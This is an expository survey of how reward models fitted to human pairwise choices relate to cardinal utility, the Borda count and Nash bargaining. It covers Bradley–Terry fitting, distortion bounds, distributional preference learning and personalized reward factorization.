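# Personalized and latent-variable reward models as sources of individual utility functions

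## Reward models, cardinal utility and what bargaining requires

A reward model is a program, nearly always a neural network, that gives each answer to a prompt a numerical score. Developers train it on the choices that people, called annotators, make between pairs of answers. They then use its scores to train an AI system such as a chatbot. Usually one reward model represents all annotators together. A personalized reward model estimates a separate scoring function for each person, or for each of several groups, so that an assistant can answer different people differently.

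Such functions could also be used in bargaining theory, a branch of economics that offers rules for choosing one outcome on behalf of people who want different things. The best-known rule, the Nash bargaining solution, requires a utility function for each person, which assigns every outcome a number reflecting how much that person wants it. Theorists usually take these functions as given, but anyone applying the rule to real people, for example to decide how one shared AI system should behave toward a public that disagrees, needs a source for them. A personalized reward model produces output of roughly the required form.

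### From choices to scores

About 40 contractors annotated the data for InstructGPT, a language model from OpenAI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that they ranked four to nine answers at a time and that the data covered some 33,000 prompts. Each ranking was split into pairs for training, with four answers yielding six pairs and nine yielding 36. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

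To get from pairs to scores, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace to Zermelo's work of 1929 on playing strengths and to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. Write $r(x,A)$ for the score of answer A to prompt $x$. The probability that a person chooses A over B is then

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

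The difference between two answers' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that the person chooses the first over the second. If the scores are equal, the person is equally likely to choose either. If answer A leads by 1, the person chooses it 73% of the time. A lead of 2 raises this to 88%, and a lead of 3 to 95%.

Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable. Suppose someone faces the same two answers ten times and picks A eight times. If A leads by $d$, the probability of that record is proportional to $\sigma(d)^8(1-\sigma(d))^2$, which is largest when $\sigma(d) = 0.8$, so the estimate is $d = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$. Real data rarely repeat a pair, and so a network has to carry what it learns from one pair over to others. For InstructGPT, the researchers took a language model with 6 billion parameters, removed its last layer and trained it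 to output a single number. Training adjusts the network to minimize

$$-\sum \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where the sum runs over all comparisons, $y_w$ is the answer that the annotator chose and $y_l$ the one that lost. This is the negative logarithm of the likelihood. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the whole procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

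The Bradley–Terry formula is a substantive assumption about people. If A's score is 1 higher than B's and B's is 1 higher than C's, then A's must be 2 higher than C's, so a person who chooses A over B 73% of the time, and B over C equally often, must choose A over C 88% of the time. Five answers have ten pairwise probabilities, which the model has to fit with four free numbers. As Fang and colleagues point out, no set of scores can represent someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

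Once the reward model exists, developers train the AI system to produce answers with high scores without straying too far from its earlier behavior. In the notation of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the system's distribution over answers, $\pi$, should maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the distribution before this stage, KL measures how far $\pi$ has moved from it, and $\beta$ is the price of moving. The solution gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. A lead of 1 in score therefore multiplies an answer's odds by $e^{1/\beta}$, and a lead of 2 multiplies them by the square of that. Ordinary training, in other words, already depends on the sizes of the score differences as well as on the order of the answers.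 Rafailov and colleagues use the same algebra backwards to train the system directly on the comparisons, with the reward function implicit in the system's own probabilities.

Explicit reward models remain central to this kind of training, according to *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026). However, in *Open Rubric System* (2026), a language model that compares answers against written criteria outperformed the strongest open scalar reward model by 5.1 points on average.

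### Ordinal and cardinal utility

Suppose a person asks for comments on a poem and prefers a gentle answer to a balanced one, and a balanced one to a blunt one. An ordinal utility function records only this order, so the numbers 10, 1 and 0 represent it as well as 10, 9 and 0 do. A cardinal utility function also records the ratios of differences between utilities, so these two sets of numbers are not equivalent. The difference between blunt and balanced is one tenth of the difference between blunt and gentle in the first set and nine tenths in the second, so the balanced answer goes from hardly better than the blunt one to nearly as good as the gentle one.

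Von Neumann and Morgenstern's classical method finds this fraction by offering the person gambles. If the person is indifferent between the balanced answer for certain and a lottery with a 90% chance of the gentle answer and a 10% chance of the blunt one, then the balanced answer's utility is nine tenths of the way from the blunt answer's to the gentle answer's. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) builds on utilities of this type. Given a few assumptions about consistency, a person has a function $u$ for which the utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. The function is unique except that $u$ can be replaced by $au + b$, for any positive $a$ and any $b$. Choosing $a$ and $b$ is like choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit, and it doesn't change the ratios of differences in utility.

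Annotators do not choose between lotteries, which are what von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem uses to measure strength of preference. A Bradley–Terry fit instead infers strength from how consistently a person chooses, so the noise in their choices sets the unit of the scores. This inference requires an extra assumption that the theorem does not supply. The theorem's own conditions are also doubtful here. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, from a course on training with human feedback, argues that essentially none of them hold for preference labels, because preferences drift during labeling, depend on context and framing, become intransitive when the answers are complex, and have many dimensions. The last objection is less serious, since a person can care about many things and still have a single utility function if their trade-offs are consistent. Preferences that are intransitive or change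 with the wording of the question are a more serious problem, because then there is no single function to estimate.

### The constant that comparisons leave open

The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on differences in score. If three answers to a prompt have scores of 2, 1 and 0, then scores of 102, 101 and 100 predict exactly the same choices, and no number of comparisons between those answers could distinguish the two sets. The added constant can also vary from prompt to prompt. Rafailov and colleagues treat two reward functions as equivalent whenever they differ by a function of the prompt alone, so that $r(x,y) - r'(x,y) = f(x)$. Equivalent functions imply the same choice probabilities. They also lead to the same trained system, because the factor $e^{f(x)/\beta}$ multiplies the weight of every answer to a prompt and cancels when the probabilities are made to sum to one.

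Developers can therefore put the zero wherever they like. The InstructGPT researchers shifted their scores so that answers written by the contractors averaged 0, and statisticians often make all the scores sum to 0. Under either convention, a negative score does not mean the answer is worse than no answer. A score of 3 on a medical question and 1 on a poem also does not mean the person was better served on the medical question.

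### The Nash bargaining solution

Nash's problem concerns two people who can cooperate in several ways and who each fall back on a known outcome if they fail to agree. That outcome is the disagreement point. If its utilities are $d_1$ and $d_2$, the Nash bargaining solution is the available outcome $o$ that maximizes the product of the two gains,

$$\big(u_1(o) - d_1\big)\,\big(u_2(o) - d_2\big),$$

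among outcomes that leave neither person worse off than disagreement. With more people the product has a factor for each.

The product follows from four conditions, which *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists in their modern form. The solution should leave no available outcome that is better for both people, and it should treat them alike when their situations are alike. It should not change when unchosen outcomes are removed, and it should not depend on the $a$ and $b$ in anyone's utility function. Nash's proof first uses the last condition to set both disagreement utilities to 0 and rescale the utilities so that the outcome with the largest product is at (1, 1). No available pair of utilities can then add up to more than 2, because some lottery between such a pair and (1, 1) would have a product above 1. The proof then enlarges the set of outcomes to a symmetric region where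 no pair adds up to more than 2. The first two conditions select (1, 1) in that region, and by the third, removing the added outcomes does not change the choice.

This rule needs more information than each person's order of preference. Suppose two people divide a pie and get nothing if they disagree. If each person's utility equals their share, the product of their utilities is $x(1-x)$, where $x$ is the first person's share, and they split the pie evenly. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) considers the case where the second person's utility is the square root of their share, which makes that person risk-averse. The product becomes $x\sqrt{1-x}$, and the first person receives two thirds. The second person ranks all possible shares the same way in both cases, so the first person's extra sixth of the pie comes entirely from the change in the ratios of utility differences.

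The rule does not need a common unit of utility between people. Replacing $u_1$ by $au_1 + b$ also moves the disagreement utility to $ad_1 + b$. This multiplies person 1's gains, and therefore every product of gains, by $a$, so the same outcome still has the largest product. Rescaling one person's utility can change the outcome under the two obvious alternatives: the utilitarian sum, which picks the outcome with the largest total utility, and max-min, which picks the outcome whose worst-off person has the highest utility.

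Nash's example illustrates the difference. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, worth 2, 2, 2, 2 and 4 to him and 4, 2, 1, 2 and 1 to Jack. Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat, worth 10, 4, 6 and 2 to Bill and 1, 1, 2 and 2 to Jack. Without a deal, each keeps his own goods, which are worth 12 to Bill and 6 to Jack. In the Nash solution, Bill trades everything except the box for the pen, the toy and the knife, so Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. The table shows the result of each rule, leaving lotteries aside, before and after a change in Jack's scale that doesn't affect his preferences.

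| Rule | Jack's utilities as given | Jack's utilities times 20 | Jack's utilities plus 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash product | Bill ends with the box, pen, toy and knife | No change | No change |
| Utilitarian sum | Bill ends with the ball, box, pen, toy and knife; Jack with the book; the whip, bat and hat can go either way | Jack gets everything | No change |
| Max-min | Goods worth 14 to each, for example the pen and toy to Bill and the rest to Jack | Bill gets everything except one item, such as the book | Bill gets everything |

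Multiplying Jack's utilities by 20 makes his gains so large that maximizing the utilitarian sum gives him everything, while the max-min rule gives nearly everything to Bill because Jack already appears so well off. *Social Choice Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, states the general conditions. The utilitarian sum needs comparable units, meaning that a gain of 1 must be the same for everyone, though each person's scale may have its own zero. Max-min needs comparable levels, so that one person can be called worse off than another, but it doesn't need a meaningful measure of differences.

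Amartya Sen extended Kenneth Arrow's impossibility result by proving that cardinal utilities without comparisons between people are still not enough for a ranking of outcomes that meets Arrow's conditions. Sen's theorem does not rule out the Nash product, which makes neither comparison, because the Nash product violates Arrow's condition that the ranking of two outcomes should depend only on how people value those two. Its ranking of two outcomes can change with the utilities at a third, the disagreement point. The Nash product uses this point in place of the comparisons between people that the other two rules make, and its solution is only as well justified as the choice of disagreement point.

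### What a reward function would have to supply

Nash bargaining requires, for each person, correct ratios of utility differences between the possible outcomes and the utility of the disagreement outcome on the same scale. The arbitrary constant in a reward model is harmless if the disagreement outcome is an answer to the same prompt, because subtracting one score from the other cancels it. If the disagreement outcome is something annotators never compared with an answer, such as having no AI system, the comparisons don't determine its utility on that scale.

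One workaround is to choose a zero by convention and multiply the scores themselves. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, add a fixed constant that keeps every value positive, and they note that different constants can lead to different policies. Suppose one policy is worth 3 to each of two people, and another is worth 1 to one person and 7 to the other. The products are 9 and 7, so the first policy is chosen. If 10 is added to every value, the products become 169 and 187, and the second policy is chosen. The larger the constant, the more closely the product follows the utilitarian sum, which requires the common unit that the Nash rule was meant to avoid.

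A single reward model fitted to everyone's choices cannot supply the individual utilities that bargaining requires, because it does not represent individuals separately. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, under ideal conditions, such a model ranks options as the Borda count, a voting rule, would. Zhong and colleagues give an example with three options in which half the population assigns A, B and C utilities of 1, ½ and 0, and the other half assigns them 0, ½ and 1. Pooled comparisons leave the three options tied. If the two utility functions are kept separate, the Nash product is ¼ for B and 0 for A and C, so B is the compromise. This calculation uses the true utilities, but in practice only people's choices are available. Bargaining therefore depends on whether scores learned from one person's choices can recover the ½, as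 well as that person's utility if there were no agreement.

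## What a single reward model fitted to many people computes

A pooled fit is one reward model trained on everyone's choices without a record of who made which. It cannot supply individual utilities. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that its scores follow the Borda order, which can differ from the order of average utility, the mean of everyone's utilities for an answer.

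### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Take one prompt with $m$ possible answers, and let $p(a,c)$ be the probability that a randomly drawn annotator chooses answer $a$ over answer $c$. The theorem assumes that developers pick the pairs uniformly at random, that they have unlimited data, and that each answer can take any score at all, without the limits of a real network. The pooled fit then finds the scores $r$ that minimize

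$$L(r) = -\sum_{a \neq c} p(a,c)\,\log \sigma\big(r(a)-r(c)\big).$$

At the minimum the derivative with respect to each score is zero. For answer $a$ this works out to

$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a)-r(c)\big) \;=\; \sum_{c \neq a} p(a,c).$$

After dividing both sides by $m-1$, the left side is the average win rate that the fitted model predicts for $a$, and the right side is the average win rate of $a$ in the data. The latter is the Borda count of $a$, so the fitted model matches every answer's Borda count exactly.

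The order of the scores follows from this equation. Adding ½ to both sides, as if $a$ had also faced itself, turns the left side into $F(r(a))$, where $F(t) = \sum_c \sigma(t - r(c))$ is the same function for every answer. Since $F$ is increasing, one answer has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues also allow a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum_a r(a)^2$, which keeps the scores finite when some answer wins every comparison. The predicted total for $a$ then differs from the observed one by $\lambda r(a)$, but $\lambda t + F(t)$ still increases with $t$, so the scores still follow the Borda order.

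Halpern and colleagues trace the matching condition to Zermelo, Bradley and Terry, and Ford, who all assumed that a Bradley–Terry model had generated the choices. The theorem holds without that assumption, so it applies to people who disagree.

In an example from the appendix of Siththaranjan and colleagues' paper, answer A has a utility of 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest. Answer B has a utility of 3 for 90% and 1 for the rest, and answer C has a utility of 2 for everyone. The average utility is highest for A, at 6, followed by B at 2.8 and C at 2. But if everyone always chooses the answer they value more, the pooled fit scores B highest, at 1.17, followed by A at 1.03 and C at 0.

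| Comparison | Share in the data | Share the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 46% |
| A over C | 60% | 74% |
| B over C | 90% | 76% |

The model's predictions are wrong for every pair, but they average out to the correct figure for each answer, which is 60% for A, 65% for B and 25% for C. B therefore gets the top score, although A has more than twice B's average utility and wins a majority against both of the others. This happens because these people's choices depend only on how they rank the answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, for people who choose without noise, the Borda count is the average of an answer's percentile positions in each person's own ranking. A would have the same Borda count if its supporters valued it at 3.1 instead of 10.

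Whether ranking answers by Borda count is a defect depends on what the summary is for. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favoring broadly acceptable answers over strongly supported ones, so that it tends to choose compromises and rank polarizing answers lower. The usual complaint is that it also rewards bland answers. Many developers replace each pair's votes with the majority's choice before fitting, which produces a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, that ranks answers by how many others they beat by majority vote.

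The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. Suppose three people prefer A to B to C, and two prefer B to A to C. If everyone chooses honestly, A has an average win rate of 80% and B has 70%. If the two supporters of B falsely choose C whenever it faces A, A falls to 60% and B, still at 70%, comes first. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe this as a weakness of training on human feedback, since a group of annotators could use it to steer a model.

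### Strong preferences count for little more than moderate ones

When annotators are inconsistent, some of the information about how strongly they feel survives pooling. Suppose ten people compare A and B, on a scale whose unit is each person's choice noise. Eight prefer A by 1 and two prefer B by 10. Average utility favors B by 1.2, since $(8 \times 1 - 2 \times 10)/10 = -1.2$. The share of comparisons that A wins is

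$$0.8\,\sigma(1) + 0.2\,\sigma(-10) \approx 0.8 \times 0.731 + 0.2 \times 0.00005 \approx 0.585,$$

so the pooled fit puts A ahead by $\ln(0.585/0.415) \approx 0.34$.

The two supporters of B already choose it almost every time, so a stronger preference could hardly change their choices. If they preferred B by 4, A and B would have equal average utility, but A would win 58.8% of comparisons. If they preferred B by 1,000, A would still win 58.5%. As long as the others prefer A by 1, the pooled fit can favor B only if B's supporters make up at least about 32% of the population, however strongly they prefer it.

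The fit would rank A and B correctly by average utility if people's choices were noisier. This is equivalent to dividing everyone's preferences by ten, so that eight people prefer A by 0.1 and two prefer B by 1. A then wins only 47.4% of comparisons, and the fit puts B ahead by 0.105, close to the true average of 0.12. The logistic function is nearly a straight line around zero, so converting the average choice probability back into a utility difference gives roughly the average difference. A pooled fit therefore approximates average utility when people's preferences are weak compared with their choice noise, and moves toward counting how many people prefer each option as preferences get stronger.

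Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, express the same effect as weights on people. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features and that feature differences between paired answers follow a normal distribution. The pooled fit then points in the direction of a weighted average of people's utility functions. Each person's weight is the average variance of their choices, so someone who wavers gets more weight than someone who is sure. Under these assumptions, the weight shrinks only in inverse proportion to the strength of the person's preferences. Doubling already strong preferences halves the weight and leaves the person's total influence about the same, as with the two supporters of B. The paper therefore goes too far in concluding that the fit ignores people with the strongest preferences.

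Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of an imaginary assistant for college applicants. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which are federal aid for low-income students. The information matters a great deal to the minority who need the grants, but an assistant trained on the pooled fit learns to leave it out. However, they warn that giving full weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

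They also identify a case in which the Borda count and average utility give the same order. Each person's utility for an answer can be written as the average utility plus a personal deviation. The two orders agree if the deviations are independent and identically distributed across answers, with a mild condition on the distribution's shape. Ordinary random error fits this description, but disagreement about values often doesn't, because some answers divide people far more than others. In the example of the ten people, eight deviate from the average difference by 2.2 in A's favor and two by 8.8 in B's. Independent, identically distributed deviations could not produce this lopsided pattern, because the difference between two of them is always distributed symmetrically around zero.

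### The scores depend on which pairs developers compare

If some answers appear in the data more often than others, the theorem still holds, but the Borda count becomes an average weighted by how often each rival appears. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show how sensitive the result can be. Their example has two types of people in equal numbers, who follow Bradley–Terry models with these utilities:

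| | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Type 2 | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

The first two answers appear equally often in the data. The pooled fit ranks the second answer above the first when the third answer's share is 2%, but ranks the first above the second when that share is 4%. The order reverses at about 3.7%. The first answer almost ties with the second, winning 49.8% of their comparisons, but it beats the third answer 57.5% of the time, while the second does so only 52.0% of the time. Extra comparisons with the third answer therefore help the first more. The order reverses even though nobody's preferences have changed and nobody ranks the third answer first. More data would not remove this effect, because the calculation already assumes an unlimited amount.

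Choice noise can also reverse the order. When all three answers are equally common, the fitted model ranks the first answer above the second. If everyone's choice noise doubles, the model ranks the second above the first. The second answer has higher average utility than the first in both cases.

Shirali and colleagues tested how often this happens with real opinions, using 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated utilities for groups of respondents and computed Borda counts under different sampling distributions. Changing the distribution altered the ranking of the options for 306 questions, or 20%, and the top option for 136. In half of the affected cases, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability between sets of options was enough. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The Borda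 count with uniform sampling put the third of four options first, while average utility put "not at all likely" first. The 20% comes from survey options with estimated utilities, so it is not a rate for chatbot data, but it suggests that the effect doesn't require contrived preferences.

For chatbots, the sampling distribution is partly accidental because developers sample candidate answers from a language model, which may produce many paraphrases of one answer and few of another. Halpern and colleagues note that adding near-duplicates of an answer can change the scores of the other answers. The duplicates raise that answer's share of the comparisons, which has the same effect as raising the share of the third answer in the example.

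### When pooled choices fit a Bradley–Terry model at all

The pooled choices of people who each follow a Bradley–Terry model do not generally follow one. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give the exact condition under which they do. For every pair that occurs in the data, the odds that $a$ beats $c$ must equal $h(a)/h(c)$, where $h$ assigns one positive number to each answer. The odds that A beats C must therefore equal the odds that A beats B times the odds that B beats C. In the first table above, those two odds are 1.5 and 9, so A would have to beat C with odds of 13.5, or 93% of the time, but it does so only 60% of the time.

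Pukdee and colleagues relate this condition to how the data were produced. If the winning and losing answers are statistically independent for a given prompt, a Bradley–Terry model always fits, and an answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among winners to its frequency among losers. Independence clearly fails when someone wrote each winning answer by editing the losing one, so the researchers suggest treating such data with suspicion.

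When the condition fails, training still converges to the Bradley–Terry model whose predicted probabilities are closest to the observed ones, as measured by KL divergence with each pair weighted by how often it occurs. Pukdee and colleagues checked this by simulating two datasets with the same closest model, one that a Bradley–Terry model could fit and one that it could not. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores were near the closest model's scores in both cases. The average error in the predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points for the first dataset and 6.6 for the second, and more data could not reduce the second figure to zero.

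A poor fit is therefore a sign that the scores misdescribe the data, but a good fit is not evidence that they measure average utility. A Bradley–Terry model fits any data on just two answers perfectly, including the choices of the ten people whose average utility is higher for B but whose pooled score is higher for A.

### What anonymous choices cannot determine

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no training method can always recover even the order of average utilities from anonymous comparisons. Their proof uses two answers, A and B, and two populations in which everyone values A at 0. In the first, half the people value B at 3 and half at −1, so B's average is 1. In the second, half value B at 1 and half at −3, so its average is −1. If everyone chooses the answer they value more, B wins half of the comparisons in each population. Because the data are identical, any method must give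 the same ranking for both populations, and that ranking is wrong for at least one of them.

This proof assumes that people choose without noise, so the data contain no information about how strong their preferences are. Noisy choices provide some of that information, but not enough to determine which option has the higher average utility. The ten people in the earlier example choose A in 58.5% of comparisons, and so would ten identical people who each prefer A by 0.34. Average utility is higher for B in the first group and for A in the second, but the anonymous data are the same for both groups. Shirali and colleagues credit the Bradley–Terry version of this result to Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, and extend it to any model in which choice probabilities vary continuously with utilities. They show that no method is guaranteed to do even slightly better than guessing, however much data it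 has.

The missing information is which choices came from the same person. In the first group, two people would choose B every time, whereas in the second, everyone would choose A about 58% of the time. Repeated comparisons from each person could therefore distinguish the two groups. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) studies how many are enough.

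The alternative is to assume something about how people differ. Aouad and colleagues assume that individual deviations from the average are symmetric, so that for every person who likes an answer more than average, another likes it less by the same amount. A majority then always prefers the answer with the higher average utility. Their method, the sign estimator, finds scores that order as many comparisons as possible correctly, ignoring the size of the score differences. The ordinary pooled fit can be wrong even when the symmetry holds. In tests that did not enforce symmetry, using simulated personas modeled on real people, the estimator reduced disagreement with the true average preference from 12% of pairs to 8%. It would also correctly rank A first in the example with three answers. In the example of the ten people, though, it would wrongly choose A, because the majority does. Anonymous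 data cannot show which kind of case applies.

The two groups of ten differ in every individual's utilities as well as in average utility, and anonymous data hide both differences. Losing the individual utilities is a problem for finding the Nash bargaining solution, which depends on them rather than on the average.

### How much average utility a pooled fit can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how bad the errors can be, which an impossibility proof does not show. A method's distortion is the highest average utility any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means the method can lose half of the achievable average utility.

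Their model gives everyone utilities between 0 and 1. A person chooses answer $a$ over answer $c$ with probability $\sigma\big(b\,(u(a)-u(c))\big)$. They call $b$ the temperature, although a higher $b$ here means less noise. If a person picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 in 99% of choices, then $b = \ln 99 \approx 4.6$.

If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

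$$\frac{b}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-b}}{1-e^{-b}},$$

which is about 2.34 when $b = 4.6$. The worst case is a population in which 1% of people value one special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the remaining 99% value the special answer at 0 and all the others at a tiny positive amount. One can set that amount so that every answer wins exactly half of its comparisons against every other. The special answer then has an average utility of 0.01 and each of the others has about 0.0043. Since every comparison looks like a coin toss, no method can find the special answer except by luck, and with many answers luck is worth almost nothing. The ratio of 0.01 to 0.0043 is the distortion.

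The formula comes from the curvature of the logistic function. The majority's tiny preferences lie where the curve is steepest, so each unit of utility changes the win rate a lot. The minority's large preference extends into the flat part, where more utility hardly changes anyone's choices. As $b$ grows, the curve flattens sooner and the bound rises without limit. For people who choose without noise, the Borda count has infinite distortion.

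The restriction to one comparison per person matters because someone from the 1% who made several comparisons would pick the special answer repeatedly, and a sufficiently elaborate method could detect the pattern. Public data can come close to this restriction. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous chatbots, had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, according to *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*. More comparisons per person help only if the method uses the fact that the same person made them. Gölz and colleagues prove the same bound, for any number of comparisons per person, for all methods that, like the pooled fit, give little probability to an answer that loses to every other answer by majority.

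The pooled fit's worst-case distortion exceeds the bound. If developers choose the highest-scoring answer, this distortion is at most the square of the expression above, or about 5.5 at $b = 4.6$. For large $b$, it is at least about $b$, twice the unavoidable amount.

In practice developers also keep the trained system close to its earlier behavior, and with this constraint the distortion can grow exponentially with $b$. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three answers in which almost all comparisons involve the third. Fitting those common comparisons makes the reward model less accurate on the rare comparisons between the first two, and it ranks those two in the wrong order. The third answer has the highest average utility, so the wrong order would not matter if the system could switch to that answer. But the system almost never gave it before training, and the constraint prevents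 it from becoming much more frequent, so the system gives the worse of the first two instead. If developers select the two answers in a pair jointly instead of independently, the distortion can be arbitrarily large.

These are worst cases, and the exponential one depends on comparing answers that the system would rarely give. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can get when the compared answers come from the system's earlier behavior.

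They also show that Nash learning from human feedback attains the minimum of 2.34, even with the limit on change. This method doesn't use scores. It searches for a policy that no other permitted policy beats in more than half of comparisons. It is named after the Nash equilibrium of a game between two policies, not the Nash bargaining solution. The method's guarantee covers average utility across the whole population, so particular groups may do much worse. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) considers whether the guarantee can hold for many overlapping groups at once, if an assistant knows enough about its users to treat them differently.

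### A spread of scores for each answer

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a method for detecting disagreement that still uses anonymous data. Distributional preference learning gives each answer a probability distribution over scores in place of a single number. In one version the network outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each answer, and the distribution is normal. The probability that $a$ beats $c$ is the probability that a random draw from $a$'s distribution exceeds a random draw from $c$'s,

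$$P(a \succ c) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(c)}{\sqrt{s(a)^2+s(c)^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training maximizes the likelihood of the observed choices, as before. In the other version the network outputs probabilities for ten evenly spaced scores. The spread represents disagreement or inconsistency in the data, and unlike ordinary statistical uncertainty it need not shrink as the data grow.

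The statistic $r^2$ summarizes the result for a dataset. It is the variance of the mean scores across answers, divided by that variance plus the average variance of the score distribution for each answer. A value of 1 would mean that the answers alone explain all differences in score. The lower the value, the more of those differences are explained by something outside the data, such as who was judging or what standard they used.

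Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which annotators judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The prompts in the two parts differed so much that a network could guess the standard from the prompt. To prevent this, the researchers had OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. GPT-3.5 agreed with the original annotators 63% of the time when it used the same standard as they did. The $r^2$ values were as follows.

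| Training data | Normal distributions | Ten-score distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detected the mixture, since $r^2$ was lowest for the combined data in each. But an $r^2$ of 0.53 came from a single standard in one version and a mixture of two in the other, so one dataset's $r^2$ isn't enough on its own to tell whether its annotators disagree. The researchers also created the conflict deliberately, using two sharply opposed standards, and disagreement between people may be harder to detect.

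The spread helped in ranking harmful answers below safe ones. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25.1% of the prompts. With the ten-score version, ranking answers by the bottom 1% of their distributions reduced this to 13.4%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. Harmful but helpful answers scored well by one standard and badly by the other, so their distributions were wide and extended to low scores.

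One problem with using this method as a source of individual utilities is that the spread it estimates depends on the assumed shape of the distributions. Shirali and colleagues prove that no standard method, meaning one that minimizes a sum of losses over anonymous comparisons, can reliably estimate how much people's utility differences vary. With only two answers, a win rate of 58.5% fits a small gap between the means with narrow distributions just as well as a large gap with wide ones. In the example of the ten people, the version with normal distributions would also always give A the higher mean, because a normal distribution is symmetric and their preferences are not.

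The other problem is that even correct distributions don't show which values belong to the same person. Suppose answer A is worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half, and the disagreement point, answer D, is worth 2 to one half and 0 to the other. If the people who value A at 3 value D at 2, everyone gains 1 from moving to A, and the Nash product favors the move. If they instead value D at 0, they gain 3, while everyone else loses 1 and would refuse. The distributions for A and D are the same in both cases. Distributional preference learning can't distinguish the cases because it estimates each answer's distribution separately, and its formula treats the two draws in a comparison as independent.

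A set of reward functions can keep that information. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains eight reward models together so that the share preferring an answer matches the share of annotators who chose it. The eight matched the annotators' votes more closely than could any single model that always picks the same winner from a given pair. Each of the eight scores every answer, so it represents one consistent set of preferences, though not those of any identified annotator.

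## Personal weights on shared reward features

The simplest way to keep people's preferences apart is to train a separate reward model on each annotator's choices, but hardly anyone provides enough data. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings et al., 2025) puts the usual requirement at thousands of comparisons. In PRISM, a dataset of chatbot feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries, participants had only 5.7 conversations on average (Lee, Kweon et al., 2026, *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*).

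Training only a small part of the network for each person still leaves too many weights to learn. Suppose a pretrained network turns every answer into 4,096 numbers, and a person's score for the answer is a weighted sum of them. Each person then has 4,096 unknown weights, and 20 comparisons are far too few to determine them. Some set of weights will almost always reproduce all 20 choices, even if the person made them by tossing a coin, so a perfect fit does not show that the weights will predict the 21st choice. In tests with annotators simulated by a language model, Shenfeld and colleagues found that separate models for each person predicted poorly and needed about 25 times as much data as a model that shares information between people.

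### One set of features, many sets of weights

To share information, a model can assume that everyone judges answers by the same features but gives them different weights. A neural network computes $d$ features of each answer, $\phi_1(x,y), \dots, \phi_d(x,y)$, and person $h$ has $d$ weights. The person's reward is the inner product of the two lists:

$$r_h(x,y) = \langle w_h, \phi(x,y)\rangle = \sum_{k=1}^{d} w_{h,k}\,\phi_k(x,y).$$

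Suppose the features are detail and warmth, and answer A has 2 units more detail than answer B but 1 unit less warmth. Someone who weights detail at 1 and warmth at 0.5 scores A higher by $2 - 0.5 = 1.5$ and chooses it 82% of the time. Someone who weights detail at −0.5 and warmth at 1 scores A lower by 2 and chooses it 12% of the time.

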